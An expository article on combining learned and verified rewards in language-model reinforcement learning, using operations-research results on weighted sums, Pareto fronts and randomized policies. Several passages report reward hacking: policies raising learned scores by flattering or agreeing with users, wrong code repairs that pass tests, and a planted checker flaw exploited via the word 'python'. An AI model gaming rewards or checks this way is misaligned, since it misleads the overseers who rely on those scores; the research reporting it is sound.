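# Weighted sums of learned and verified rewards and what they miss

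## Learned rewards, verified rewards and their weighted sum

A large language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Its developers then train it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to prompts, each response receives a number called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make responses with high rewards more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it defines a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt.

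Most of these rewards are either learned or verified. A learned reward is the output of a second model trained on people's (or another AI system's) choices between responses. A verified reward is the output of a program that checks the response, for example by running tests on code or comparing a final answer with an answer key. Training on learned rewards is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and training on verified rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

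Many tasks call for both learned and verified rewards. A user who asks for a program, for example, wants it to work and to be readable. The usual solution is a weighted sum, which multiplies each reward by a fixed weight and adds the results. In *G3PO*, Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers rarely combine the two rewards in any other way.

### Scores from preference data

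No one can write a program that measures helpfulness, so developers collect comparisons instead. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. The standard statistical model of such choices, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, gives each response y a hidden score r(y) and makes the chance of winning depend only on the gap between two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂))

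Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it about 88%.

To turn this into a reward model, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, developers take a language model and add a small output layer that produces one number for a prompt and its response. They then train the network to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average, over all the comparisons:

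loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave all the predicted choices unchanged. A learned score therefore has no natural zero, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, warns against reading it as an absolute measure of quality. This makes the score awkward to add to anything else. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of reward in one training run and divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the checker's scale.

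A model can also supply the comparisons. For its reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek used another of its models as the judge. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the judge scored each pair four times, with the two responses in random order. The developers kept only the pairs with a clear average difference in score and made sure that chosen and rejected responses had similar lengths overall, which left 66,000 pairs.

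These precautions respond to known faults. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer responses are overrepresented among the chosen ones in preference datasets, and that annotators reward responses that flatter or agree with them. A reward model fitted to such choices can learn the same biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for these biases in five reward models, most of which were near the top of a public ranking. When the researchers made correct answers sound uncertain, the models' accuracy in preferring them to wrong answers fell by 22.6% on average. They also added a user's mistaken suggestion to questions whose answers a model had already ranked correctly. The wrong answer then scored higher about 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model.

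The oldest of the five models favored wordy answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated their data to prevent this, overcorrected and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

So a policy can inflate its learned score by sounding surer or agreeing more, without getting any better. Training hard against the score can widen this gap between score and quality, which researchers call overoptimization. A separate problem is that annotators disagree. If half like terse code and half like heavy commenting, the fitted model still produces a single number. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this number reflects one way of aggregating people's views and is not a neutral "human preference".

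### Scores from a checker

A verified reward comes from a program that checks the response, so it needs no model of human preferences. For a mathematics problem, the program extracts the final answer, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the answer key, returning 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a coding problem, it runs the code on test inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. The reward can be 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, or it can be the share of tests that pass. The same response always gets the same score, and scoring takes very little computation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, adds that flattery does not raise a response's score on a test suite.

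The most obvious limitation of verified rewards is coverage, because somebody has to supply an answer key or a set of tests. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) note in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* that reference answers can be hard to obtain and hard to check against. Condolence letters and career advice have no reference answer to match.

Yin and colleagues trained copies of one small model on 5,000 prompts each, varying the prompts and the reward. The copy trained on mathematics with a checker won 29.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended conversation, while the copy trained on chat prompts with a reward model won 61.2%. Their scores on a mathematics test were almost the same, at 79.8% and 79.2% respectively. The researchers suggest that a strong reward model may itself encode something about correctness, which would make the two rewards less distinct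 than they appear. However, the runs lasted only 60 iterations, which gives a policy little time to start exploiting a reward model's weaknesses.

Checkers also make mistakes on the tasks they apply to. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of these errors. Rule-based checkers of mathematical answers are nearly always right when they accept an answer, but they reject roughly 7% to 14% of correct ones. On general science questions, rule-based checkers reject around half of the correct answers. In one audit in the survey, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct.

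Many of these rejections have trivial causes. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) rewrote nearly 5,000 reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning and tested four widely used checkers on them. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. For one checker in its default setup, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and a period at the end of an expression could be enough to get an answer rejected. Another checker accepted wrong answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more, because its rounding tolerance grew with the size of the number.

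Unit tests tend to accept wrong code more often than they reject correct code. Gupta and Joshi describe an attack on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, in which a program searched for wrong repairs that would still pass the tests. It found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. A perfect test score therefore doesn't guarantee that the code is correct.

How much an error matters depends on whether the policy can exploit it. Gupta and Joshi read the evidence as showing that random errors mostly slow learning, whereas a wrong acceptance that the policy can learn to trigger may ruin the training run. They cite an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, who planted a flaw in an arithmetic checker so that the word "python" could get a wrong answer accepted. True accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the flaw.

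### Where the adding happens

Developers who combine the two rewards may be doing quite different things. The most direct method gives one response both scores and adds them. With v for the verified reward, p for the learned reward and a weight a between 0 and 1, the response's total is

R = a·v + (1 − a)·p

Pronesti and colleagues tested this sum with a = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. DeepSeek also added scores for a single response, though not a learned and a verified reward. To stop R1 from mixing languages in its reasoning, DeepSeek added the share of words in the target language directly to the final reward.

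A developer can instead mix prompts that each carry one kind of reward, so that the two kinds combine only when the algorithm averages the updates from a whole batch. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) gives each checkable prompt its own verifier and uses a learned model to score the rest. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) likewise puts mathematics, code, chat and safety into a single reinforcement learning run. No individual response trades passed tests for a higher learned score, or the reverse. The two goals still compete because every prompt updates the same network, and the share of each kind of prompt in the batch acts as a weight. DeepSeek's notation can mislead because it writes the reward for a mixed batch as a sum of a reasoning term and a general term, when in fact rules score the mathematics prompts and a reward model scores the general prompts.

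Training can also start with one reward and introduce the other later. DeepSeek's second stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps and used preference-based rewards only in the last 400. The developers had found that more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits flaws in the reward.

### One training step

Suppose a prompt asks for a short program and comes with 20 unit tests, and the policy can give only three responses. Let v be the share of tests passed and p the learned score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Response A passes every test, but the reward model gives it a low score, perhaps because the code is hard to read. Response B is neatly laid out but passes only 4 tests. Response C passes 11 tests and gets a middling learned score.

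| Response | v | p | R with a = 0.8 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.84 | +1.30 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.36 | −1.13 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | −0.17 |

The most common algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It first samples a group of responses to one prompt from the current policy. DeepSeek used groups of 16; the group here contains A, B and C once each. The checker and the reward model score every response, and the weighted sum combines its two scores into one number. With a = 0.8, response A gets 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84.

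GRPO then compares each response with its group:

advantageᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The mean here is 0.583 and the standard deviation is 0.197, which give the last column of the table. Response C has a negative advantage only because its total is slightly below the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the effect of the weight a, but the main purpose of the comparison is to supply a baseline. PPO, an older algorithm, gets its baseline from a second network about the same size as the policy, which GRPO doesn't need.

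The update itself rests on an identity that Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive from the goal of maximizing average reward. The gradient of the average reward equals the average of R(y) × ∇log π(y), where π(y) is the probability that the policy gives response y. An algorithm can estimate this from samples alone, by raising the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward. GRPO puts the advantage in place of the reward, so that responses below the group's average become less likely. Its full objective is the average, over all responses and all their tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time), of

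min(ρ·advantageᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·advantageᵢ) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The ratio ρ compares a token's probability under the updated policy with its probability when the sample was drawn. Clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio more than ε away from 1 in the rewarded direction. Every token of a response gets the same advantage. The update does not depend on whether a response's reward came from the tests or from the reward model.

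The last term is the KL penalty. It charges the policy for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning began:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The sum is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they separate, and β sets the price.

If training could run to perfection with R, β and π_ref held fixed, the result would have a simple form. *Learning When to Think* (2026) gives the short derivation. One maximizes the average of R minus β times the KL penalty, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivative for each response to zero gives R(y) − β(log π(y) − log π_ref(y) + 1) + λ = 0, where λ is the multiplier for the adding-up condition. Solving for π(y) gives

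π\*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists know this as the Boltzmann distribution, and the language-model literature largely rediscovered it, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026).

In the example, suppose the reference model gives A, B and C a probability of one third each. With a = 0.8 and β = 1, the best policy gives A 42%, C 32% and B 26%. With β = 0.1, it gives A 94%, C 5% and B 1%. The smaller β is, the more the policy concentrates on the response with the highest weighted sum and the further it moves from the reference model. In either case, the trade-off between the two rewards is constant. With a = 0.8, losing 0.1 of v lowers the weighted sum as much as losing 0.4 of p, whether the program passes nearly all of its tests or hardly any.

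Real training only loosely follows the formula. DeepSeek set β to 0.001, and under the formula a difference of 0.01 in R would then multiply the odds between two responses by about 22,000. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the reference was not fixed. Yin and colleagues set β to zero, and *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trains a model for science and mathematics problems, dropped the penalty because there was not enough memory to hold a reference model. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also changes how much the penalty counts, as *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows. The formula is still useful for seeing which responses a given R favors.

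### The Pareto front

One response dominates another if it is at least as good on both rewards and strictly better on one. The Pareto front is the set of responses that no other response dominates, so improving on any of them on one reward means doing worse on the other. All three responses in the example are on the front, because A passes the most tests, followed by C and then B, and their learned scores are in the reverse order. A fourth response at (0.5, 0.5) would not be on it, since C beats it on both rewards.

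A developer might reasonably want any of the three. Someone shipping software would take A, and someone who wants partly working code that a colleague can read and finish might take C. The weighted sum lets a developer adjust only the weight a, and there may be options among the three that no value of a selects. Operations researchers call such options unsupported points.

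## What operations research shows about weighted sums

Engineers and operations researchers were combining conflicting objectives long before language models existed. A bridge should be light, rigid and stable, for example, but improving one of these usually worsens another. A scalarization is any method that turns several objectives into one number, and the weighted sum is the simplest. Emmerich and Deutz (2025) note in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* that classical work mostly reduced multi-objective problems to single-objective ones. Researchers therefore know a good deal about which options a weighted sum can and cannot select.

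### An option that no weight selects

The three programs from the earlier example have test and learned scores (v, p) of (1.0, 0.2) for A, (0.2, 1.0) for B and (0.55, 0.55) for C. With weight a on the tests, their totals are

A: 0.2 + 0.8a  B: 1 − 0.8a  C: 0.55

The totals of A and B always average 0.6, so the higher of the two is always at least 0.6, and C, the compromise, never wins, whatever the value of a. B wins when a is below 0.5, and A wins when it is above. Moving a from 0.49 to 0.51 therefore replaces a program that passes 4 tests with one that passes all 20.

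A plot of the three responses, with v on one axis and p on the other, shows why. All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weight a sets the line's tilt. Maximizing the sum means moving the line outward until it reaches the last option. A is the last option reached at some tilts, and B at others. C lies slightly below the segment from A to B, where v + p = 1.2, so the line reaches A or B after C at every tilt. If C scored 0.62 on both objectives, it would lie above the segment and have the highest weighted sum, but only for a between 0.475 and 0.525.

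### The two theorems

The first theorem is that if both weights are positive, any option that maximizes the weighted sum is on the Pareto front. If another option dominated it, that option would be at least as good on both scores and better on one, so its weighted sum would be higher, which is a contradiction. The proof works for a front of any shape and for any number of options. Raimundo, Ferreira and Von Zuben (2023), in *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives*, credit the result to Arthur Geoffrion's work of 1968.

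Both weights should be positive. Setting a = 1 gives the learned score no weight, so two programs that pass every test tie even if one has a learned score of 0.2 and the other 0.7. Maximizing the sum may then select the program with the lower learned score. That program is only weakly Pareto optimal, which means that no other program beats it on both scores.

The second theorem is a converse of the first and needs an extra condition. The condition applies to the set of attainable score pairs, enlarged to include every pair that some attainable pair matches or beats on both scores. If this enlarged set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight segment between any two of its points, then every point on the Pareto front maximizes the weighted sum for some a from 0 to 1.

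The proof uses the supporting hyperplane theorem, by which every edge point of a convex set lies on a straight line that has the whole set on one side. A Pareto-optimal point must lie on the edge of the enlarged set. If it lay in the interior, both scores could rise slightly within the set, so some attainable pair would dominate the point. The line through this point has the form w₁v + w₂p = constant, with the set on the side where the sum is no larger. Neither weight can be negative, because the enlarged set contains pairs with arbitrarily low scores, and a negative weight would make the sum arbitrarily large there. Dividing both weights by their total gives a and 1 − a.

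The example fails the condition. The midpoint between A and B is (0.6, 0.6), and no response matches or beats it. (A policy that chose randomly between A and B would reach that point on average, which is a separate matter.)

The theorems leave a small gap because the first requires positive weights and the second allows a weight of zero. Suppose the attainable pairs fill a quarter circle, v² + p² ≤ 1. The point (1, 0) is on the front, but only a = 1 selects it. Near that point, giving up 0.01 of v gains about 0.14 of p, and giving up 0.0001 gains about 0.014. The gain in p per unit of v lost grows without limit as the loss shrinks, so any positive weight on p makes some loss of v worthwhile. Geoffrion defined "proper efficiency" to exclude points like this.

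The convexity condition holds more often in some fields than in others. De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026), in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, studied programs that decide where to place material in a structure. Earlier work had often reported smooth, convex fronts for this task. They found that a front could consist of segments from several local fronts, each belonging to a different family of designs. Where the segments met, the front could bend inward or break off, and no weights could recover the parts that bent inward.

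### Even weights, uneven solutions

A developer who doesn't know which compromise is best might try a = 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9 and compare the results. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, explain why this often works badly even when the front is convex. Each weight selects the point where the front has a particular slope, and equal steps in the weight rarely produce evenly spaced points along the front.

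Suppose the best attainable learned score, p, falls as the share of tests passed, v, rises, with p = 1 − v². If the share of tests passed has weight a, the weighted sum is a·v + (1 − a)(1 − v²). Setting its derivative to zero shows that the sum is largest at v = a / (2(1 − a)) for a up to 2/3. For larger a, it is largest at v = 1.

| a | v | p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
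| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The first three weights give nearly the same learned score, and the last three give exactly the same solution. Nearly all of the change happens between 0.4 and 0.7. To get v = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, a developer would have to set a to 0.33, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.67. A straight front, p = 1 − v, is even worse because every weight except 0.5 gives one of the two ends, and at 0.5 all the points tie.

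One remedy is to use each result to choose the next weight. Non-inferior set estimation, which Raimundo and colleagues extend, first optimizes each objective alone. It then chooses the weights at which the two solutions tie. If optimizing the new weighted sum finds a point with a better total, the method repeats the step between that point and each of the two solutions. Otherwise it stops searching there. A and B tie at a = 0.5, with totals of 0.6. C's total is only 0.55, so the method stops without finding C. Better-chosen weights can improve the spacing, but they can't reach an unsupported point. More recently, *SURF* (2026) adjusts the weight with the aim of moving evenly along the front.

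Das and Dennis later replaced weights for this purpose with the normal-boundary intersection method. It places evenly spaced points on the line between the single-objective solutions and searches outward from each at right angles to the line. In MIT lecture notes, de Weck and Willcox describe the resulting spread as remarkably even. They add that the method can return dominated points if the front bends inward far enough, so the user has to filter the results.

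### What a weight means

The effect of a weight depends on the units of the scores, which is one reason a = 0.8 does not mean that correctness is 80% of what matters. Suppose the reward model's scores ran from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 1. With a = 0.8, response A would total 1.6, C 2.64 and B 4.16. B, the program that passes 4 tests, would win, although correctness nominally had four times the weight of the learned score. On the original scale, the same ranking corresponds to a weight of about 0.17 on correctness. Yin and colleagues' decision to divide their reward model's scores by 20 was therefore a decision about priorities as well as a technical convenience.

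Putting both scores on a common scale fixes the units, but the weights still don't determine how much of each score the developer gets. They only set an exchange rate between the scores, and the result also depends on the exchange rates available along the front. With a = 0.7, the front p = 1 − v² gives v = 1 and p = 0, so the learned score is zero despite its 30% weight. The quarter circle gives v = 0.92 and p = 0.39 for the same weights. Equal weights don't always produce equal scores either, since a = 0.5 gives v = 0.5 and p = 0.75 on the first front.

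Someone who knows the acceptable exchange rate between objectives can write it down, but most people know other things, such as which finished result they would prefer or what failure rate they could tolerate. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes this difficulty at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, where managers trade off objectives such as cost and service quality. Their preferences are usually qualitative, and even managers who can give numerical weights may find them hard to interpret, because scales, units and nonlinear trade-offs all affect the decision. Finding suitable weights can then take many expensive attempts, and with a language model, each attempt may require another training run.

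### How many options the weights miss

The convexity condition often fails when the options are separate items, as in scheduling, routing or choosing what to pack. Responses from a language model are separate items too, so this part of the literature applies most closely to them.

Bachtler (2026) warns in *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* that researchers use several conflicting definitions of "supported". Under the definition used here, a point on the Pareto front is supported if it maximizes the weighted sum for some weights, even if it ties with other points. Suppose a response D scored exactly (0.6, 0.6). It would tie with A and B at a = 0.5 and lose to one of them at any other weight. D is therefore supported, but even at a = 0.5 a developer would get it only by luck. A and B are extreme supported points, meaning corners of the outer boundary. Bachtler proves that, under mild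 conditions, at least one extreme point maximizes the weighted sum for every choice of weights.

In *Computing Tchebychev weight space decomposition for multiobjective discrete optimization problems*, Perini, Helfrich and colleagues worked through an integer problem with 3 objectives and 25 variables. Its front contained 69 points, of which only 20 were extreme supported points. A developer who tried every possible set of weights could therefore miss the other 49, or 71% of the available compromises.

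The same pattern is common in other problems. *On Supportedness in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) reports that unsupported points typically outnumber supported ones in problems of this type, and credits the observation to Visée and colleagues (1998). *A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm* (2019) notes that most Pareto-optimal solutions to an integer problem may be unsupported.

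Weighted sums can miss many points without losing much, because a missed point may lie very close to one that some weight selects. Sayın (2024), in *Supported nondominated points as a representation of the nondominated set*, tested this on knapsack problems, which involve choosing what to pack within a limit, and on assignment problems, which involve matching people to jobs. The supported points almost always represented the whole front well, even though they were in the minority.

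Könen and Stiglmayr (2026), in *Supportedness in Multi-Objective Minimum Cost Flow Problem*, found a limit to this result. They studied networks in which each link can carry several units of flow. As the capacities grew, the extreme supported points alone became a poor representation. The full set of supported points remained a good one because it also includes points like D, which can at best tie for the best weighted sum.

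One of their measures was hypervolume, the size of the region that a set of points dominates. In the three-response example, A and B together dominate an area of 0.36, measured from the origin. Adding C raises this to about 0.48, so losing C reduces the total by a quarter. With thousands of responses, many of the gaps between supported points might be much smaller. None of these studies counted responses from a language model, so their percentages don't apply directly to one. The studies do show that the number of unsupported points is a poor measure of the harm, and that a developer would also need to know how far those points are from the nearest supported ones.

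### Constraints, distances and targets

Operations researchers have several standard ways to reach unsupported points. The epsilon-constraint method, which Haimes, Lasdon and Wismer published in 1971, optimizes one objective and sets a minimum for the other:

maximize p subject to v ≥ c

With c = 0.5, responses A and C qualify, and C wins because its learned score is higher. The method selects B for any c up to 0.2, C for c above 0.2 and up to 0.55, and A for c above 0.55 and up to 1. It can reach every point on the front, whatever the front's shape. Setting c equal to a Pareto-optimal option's own v selects that option, because any other qualifying option with a higher p would dominate it, and no option dominates a Pareto-optimal one.

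A threshold like "at least half the tests must pass" is also easier to interpret than a weight. The main drawback, De Weer and colleagues explain, is that the problem may have no solution. If the best available program passes 60% of its tests, a threshold of 95% rules out every response. A threshold that every response meets changes nothing. In De Weer and colleagues' experiments, the method could also leave clusters and gaps along the front. Solving the constrained problem with a Lagrange multiplier reintroduces a weight, but the algorithm adjusts it.

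The weighted Chebyshev distance (also spelled Tchebycheff) measures how far an option falls short of an ideal point and counts only the worse shortfall. With (1, 1) as the ideal, the problem is

minimize max{ w₁(1 − v), w₂(1 − p) }

If both weights are 1, A and B each have a distance of 0.8, because each falls that far short on one score. C wins with a distance of 0.45. For A to win, a shortfall on the tests must count at least about 1.8 times as much as a shortfall on the learned score. For B to win, the reverse must hold.

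Options at the same Chebyshev distance lie on a right-angled corner instead of a straight line, and a corner can fit into an inward bend. Every Pareto-optimal point therefore has the smallest distance under some choice of weights. If the point has shortfalls s₁ and s₂, weights of 1/s₁ and 1/s₂ give it a distance of exactly 1. An option with a smaller distance would have a smaller shortfall on both scores, so it would dominate the point, which Pareto optimality rules out. (If a shortfall is zero, moving the ideal point slightly further out makes it positive.) Perini and colleagues credit the method to Bowman in 1976 and this result to Steuer and Choo in 1983. In their integer problem, the Chebyshev distance reached all 69 points.

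Giagkiozis and Fleming (2015), in *Methods for Multi-Objective Optimization*, add that the method guarantees only weak Pareto optimality. When two options have the same worst shortfall, the distance does not reflect any difference between them on the other score.

These guarantees assume that the algorithm finds the true optimum, which a learning algorithm may not do. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compared the two scalarizations in multi-objective reinforcement learning, using 11 weight settings in small simulated environments. The weighted sum had trouble reaching the inward-bending parts of the front. The Chebyshev version found several solutions there but missed part of the front. Both also lost some good solutions they had found earlier in training.

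The advantage also disappears if the objectives hardly conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026) used Chebyshev distances to improve harnesses, the software that lets a language model work as an agent. On the benchmark SecRepoBench, early rounds of the search produced only two harnesses on the front. By the last round, a single harness was best on both objectives, so a weighted sum with any positive weights would have selected it.

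Goal programming is the third classical approach. The user sets a target for each score, g₁ and g₂, and penalizes only shortfalls from it:

minimize w₁·max(0, g₁ − v) + w₂·max(0, g₂ − p)

With both targets at 0.5 and equal weights, C has no penalty, while A and B each have a penalty of 0.3. The result depends heavily on the targets. A response at (0.5, 0.5) also has no penalty, although C is better on both scores, so modest targets can produce a dominated solution. If both targets are 1, the penalty becomes w₁(1 − v) + w₂(1 − p). Minimizing this penalty is the same as maximizing a weighted sum, so again no choice of weights selects C.

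A weighted sum can also rank C first if the developer transforms the scores nonlinearly before adding them. For example, adding the logarithms of v and p ranks responses by v·p, which is 0.20 for A and B and 0.30 for C. Changing the units of either score does not have this effect, because stretching or shifting an axis does not bend a straight line.

### When the checker can only pass or fail

Papers on language models often reduce these results to a single short claim. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025), for example, states that linear scalarization "provably fails to capture non-convex regions of the Pareto front". This is true, but it doesn't apply to one of the most common setups, in which a checker returns 0 or 1 and a single reward model supplies the other score.

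For any one prompt, at most two score pairs can then be on the front. A correct response is dominated if another correct response has a higher learned score, and the same holds among incorrect responses. If the best correct pair is (1, p₁) and the best incorrect pair is (0, p₀), the correct one dominates when p₀ is no higher than p₁, and the front is a single point.

If p₀ is higher, both pairs are on the front and both are supported. The correct response wins when

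a / (1 − a) > p₀ − p₁

and the incorrect one wins when the inequality is reversed. If learned scores run from 0 to 1, their difference can't exceed 1, so any a above 0.5 is enough for the correct response to win. If they run from 0 to 20, a may have to exceed 20/21, or about 0.95. The developer's problem in this setup is to get the scale right, since there is no third option for the weights to miss.

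Bachtler proves that a lexicographic optimum is always an extreme supported point, whatever the shape of the front. A lexicographic optimum is the option that is best on one objective, with the other objectives breaking ties in a fixed order. The result covers the case of a 0/1 checker, where every point on the front is a lexicographic optimum. The best correct response is the optimum when correctness comes first, and the best incorrect response is the optimum when the learned score comes first, provided that it scores strictly higher than the best correct response.

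The argument extends to a set of equally weighted prompts if the policy can choose one response to each prompt independently. Suppose that on three prompts the best incorrect response has a learned score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 higher than the best correct one. Switching to the incorrect response lowers v by one point on any of the prompts, so the best first switch adds 0.6 to the learned score, the second 0.3 and the third 0.1. Because each switch adds less than the one before, the front bends outward and every point on it is supported.

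A graded checker removes this regularity. If the reward is the share of tests passed, failing two tests might raise the learned score a lot on one prompt, while failing nine raises it only a little on another. Choosing where to fail tests then resembles a knapsack problem, which usually has many unsupported points. Even a single prompt can have an unsupported response, such as C, which passes 11 of 20 tests.

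A third objective has the same effect even if the checker only passes or fails programs. Suppose three programs all pass, and one reward model scores them for readability and another for brevity, giving (1.0, 0.2), (0.2, 1.0) and (0.55, 0.55). The correctness term is the same for all three, so it cancels out. The choice is then the same as the one between A, B and C, and no set of weights selects the third program.

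## Why randomized policies change the non-convexity argument

The comparisons so far were between single responses, but a language model samples its response from a probability distribution, and training maximizes the average reward over those samples. A policy that writes A half the time and B half the time averages (1.0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6 on the tests and 0.6 on the learned score. A policy that always writes C averages 0.55 on both. The mixture beats C on both averages, even though neither A nor B is balanced.

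C is on the Pareto front of responses, but the policy of always giving C is not on the Pareto front of policies, because some randomized policy matches its average on every reward and exceeds it on at least one. C does not have the highest weighted sum under any choice of weights, but this doesn't matter to a developer who cares only about averages.

Papers on language models often leave this step out. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, quoted earlier, and *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) both state flatly that linear scalarization cannot recover policies in the non-convex regions of the front. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) says only that the method "may fail" there. The question is whether the front of a randomized policy has such regions.

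### The attainable averages form a convex set

For a single prompt, the answer takes one line. If π(y) is the probability of response y, the two averages are

average v = Σ π(y)·v(y)  average p = Σ π(y)·p(y)

A policy's average learned reward and average verified reward are both linear in its probabilities. Mixing two policies half and half gives a policy whose averages are halfway between theirs, so the set of attainable averages is convex. In the example, this set is the triangle with corners A, B and C, and its upper right edge is the segment from A to B.

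Tasks with many steps are harder because the probabilities of successive choices multiply. The standard model is a Markov decision process, in which an agent observes a state, chooses an action, receives rewards and moves to a new state. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the attainable average returns still form a convex set if the agent may choose its actions at random. They note that researchers had believed otherwise for more than a decade, and that this belief was the main reason for thinking weighted sums miss good policies.

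One of their two proofs uses the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy takes each action in each state. The lecture notes by Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, set it out clearly. For a policy π and a discount factor γ below 1, let

μ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t)

The average return on each objective is the sum of μ(s, a) times the reward for taking action a in state s. It is therefore linear in μ, although it isn't linear in the policy's action probabilities. The possible values of μ are the nonnegative numbers that satisfy one balance equation for each state s′:

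Σₐ μ(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a)·μ(s, a)

Here p₀ is the distribution of starting states. The left side is the discounted time spent in s′, and the right side is the flow into it. If two occupancy measures satisfy these equations, so does any weighted average of them, because the equations are linear. Each such average μ is the occupancy measure of a policy that takes action a in state s with probability μ(s, a) / Σ_b μ(s, b). Mixing the occupancy measures of two policies therefore gives a third policy whose average returns lie on the line segment between theirs.

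For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Suppose program A begins with "def" and program B with "import". The mixed policy chooses each first token half the time, and after "def" it continues as A does. Averaging the next-token probabilities of a model that writes A and one that writes B equally at every step would be wrong because the output could begin as one program and depart from it partway through. The occupancy formula avoids this by weighting each model's prediction by the probability that the model would have written the text so far.

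Because the attainable set is convex, the second theorem in the previous section applies, and every Pareto-optimal pair of averages maximizes the weighted sum for some weights. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) strengthened this result in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*. With finitely many states and actions, the attainable set is a polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners, and strictly positive weights are enough to reach every Pareto-optimal policy. No Pareto-optimal point therefore requires a weight of zero, as one did on the quarter circle.

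Grand-Clément gives a short proof. It starts with a Pareto-optimal pair (v\*, p\*) and maximizes v + p over all attainable pairs with v ≥ v\* and p ≥ p\*. Only (v\*, p\*) meets both constraints. Linear programming duality then replaces the constraints with multipliers λ₁, λ₂ ≥ 0 such that (v\*, p\*) maximizes (1 + λ₁)v + (1 + λ₂)p, whose weights are both at least 1, over all attainable pairs.

All of this depends on randomization. Qiu and colleagues show that if the policy must be deterministic, some Pareto-optimal policies may not maximize the weighted sum for any choice of weights. The earlier example, in which the developer had to pick A, B or C, is the single-prompt case.

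The proof also assumes that both objectives share the same environment. Grand-Clément gives an example with two environments in which the same two actions have opposite effects. A policy with no memory that picks each action half the time has average returns of 0.67 and 2.67. A policy that remembers its earlier actions can raise the second return to 3.33 without lowering the first. The attainable set is always convex when policies can use memory, but can bend inward when they can't. A language model that conditions each token on the whole conversation has this memory.

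### Curved parameters, straight fronts

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* argues that weighted sums can run into trouble because sampling from a neural network creates "highly non-linear and non-convex mappings from parameters to objectives". The mappings do have these properties, but that does not determine the shape of the Pareto front.

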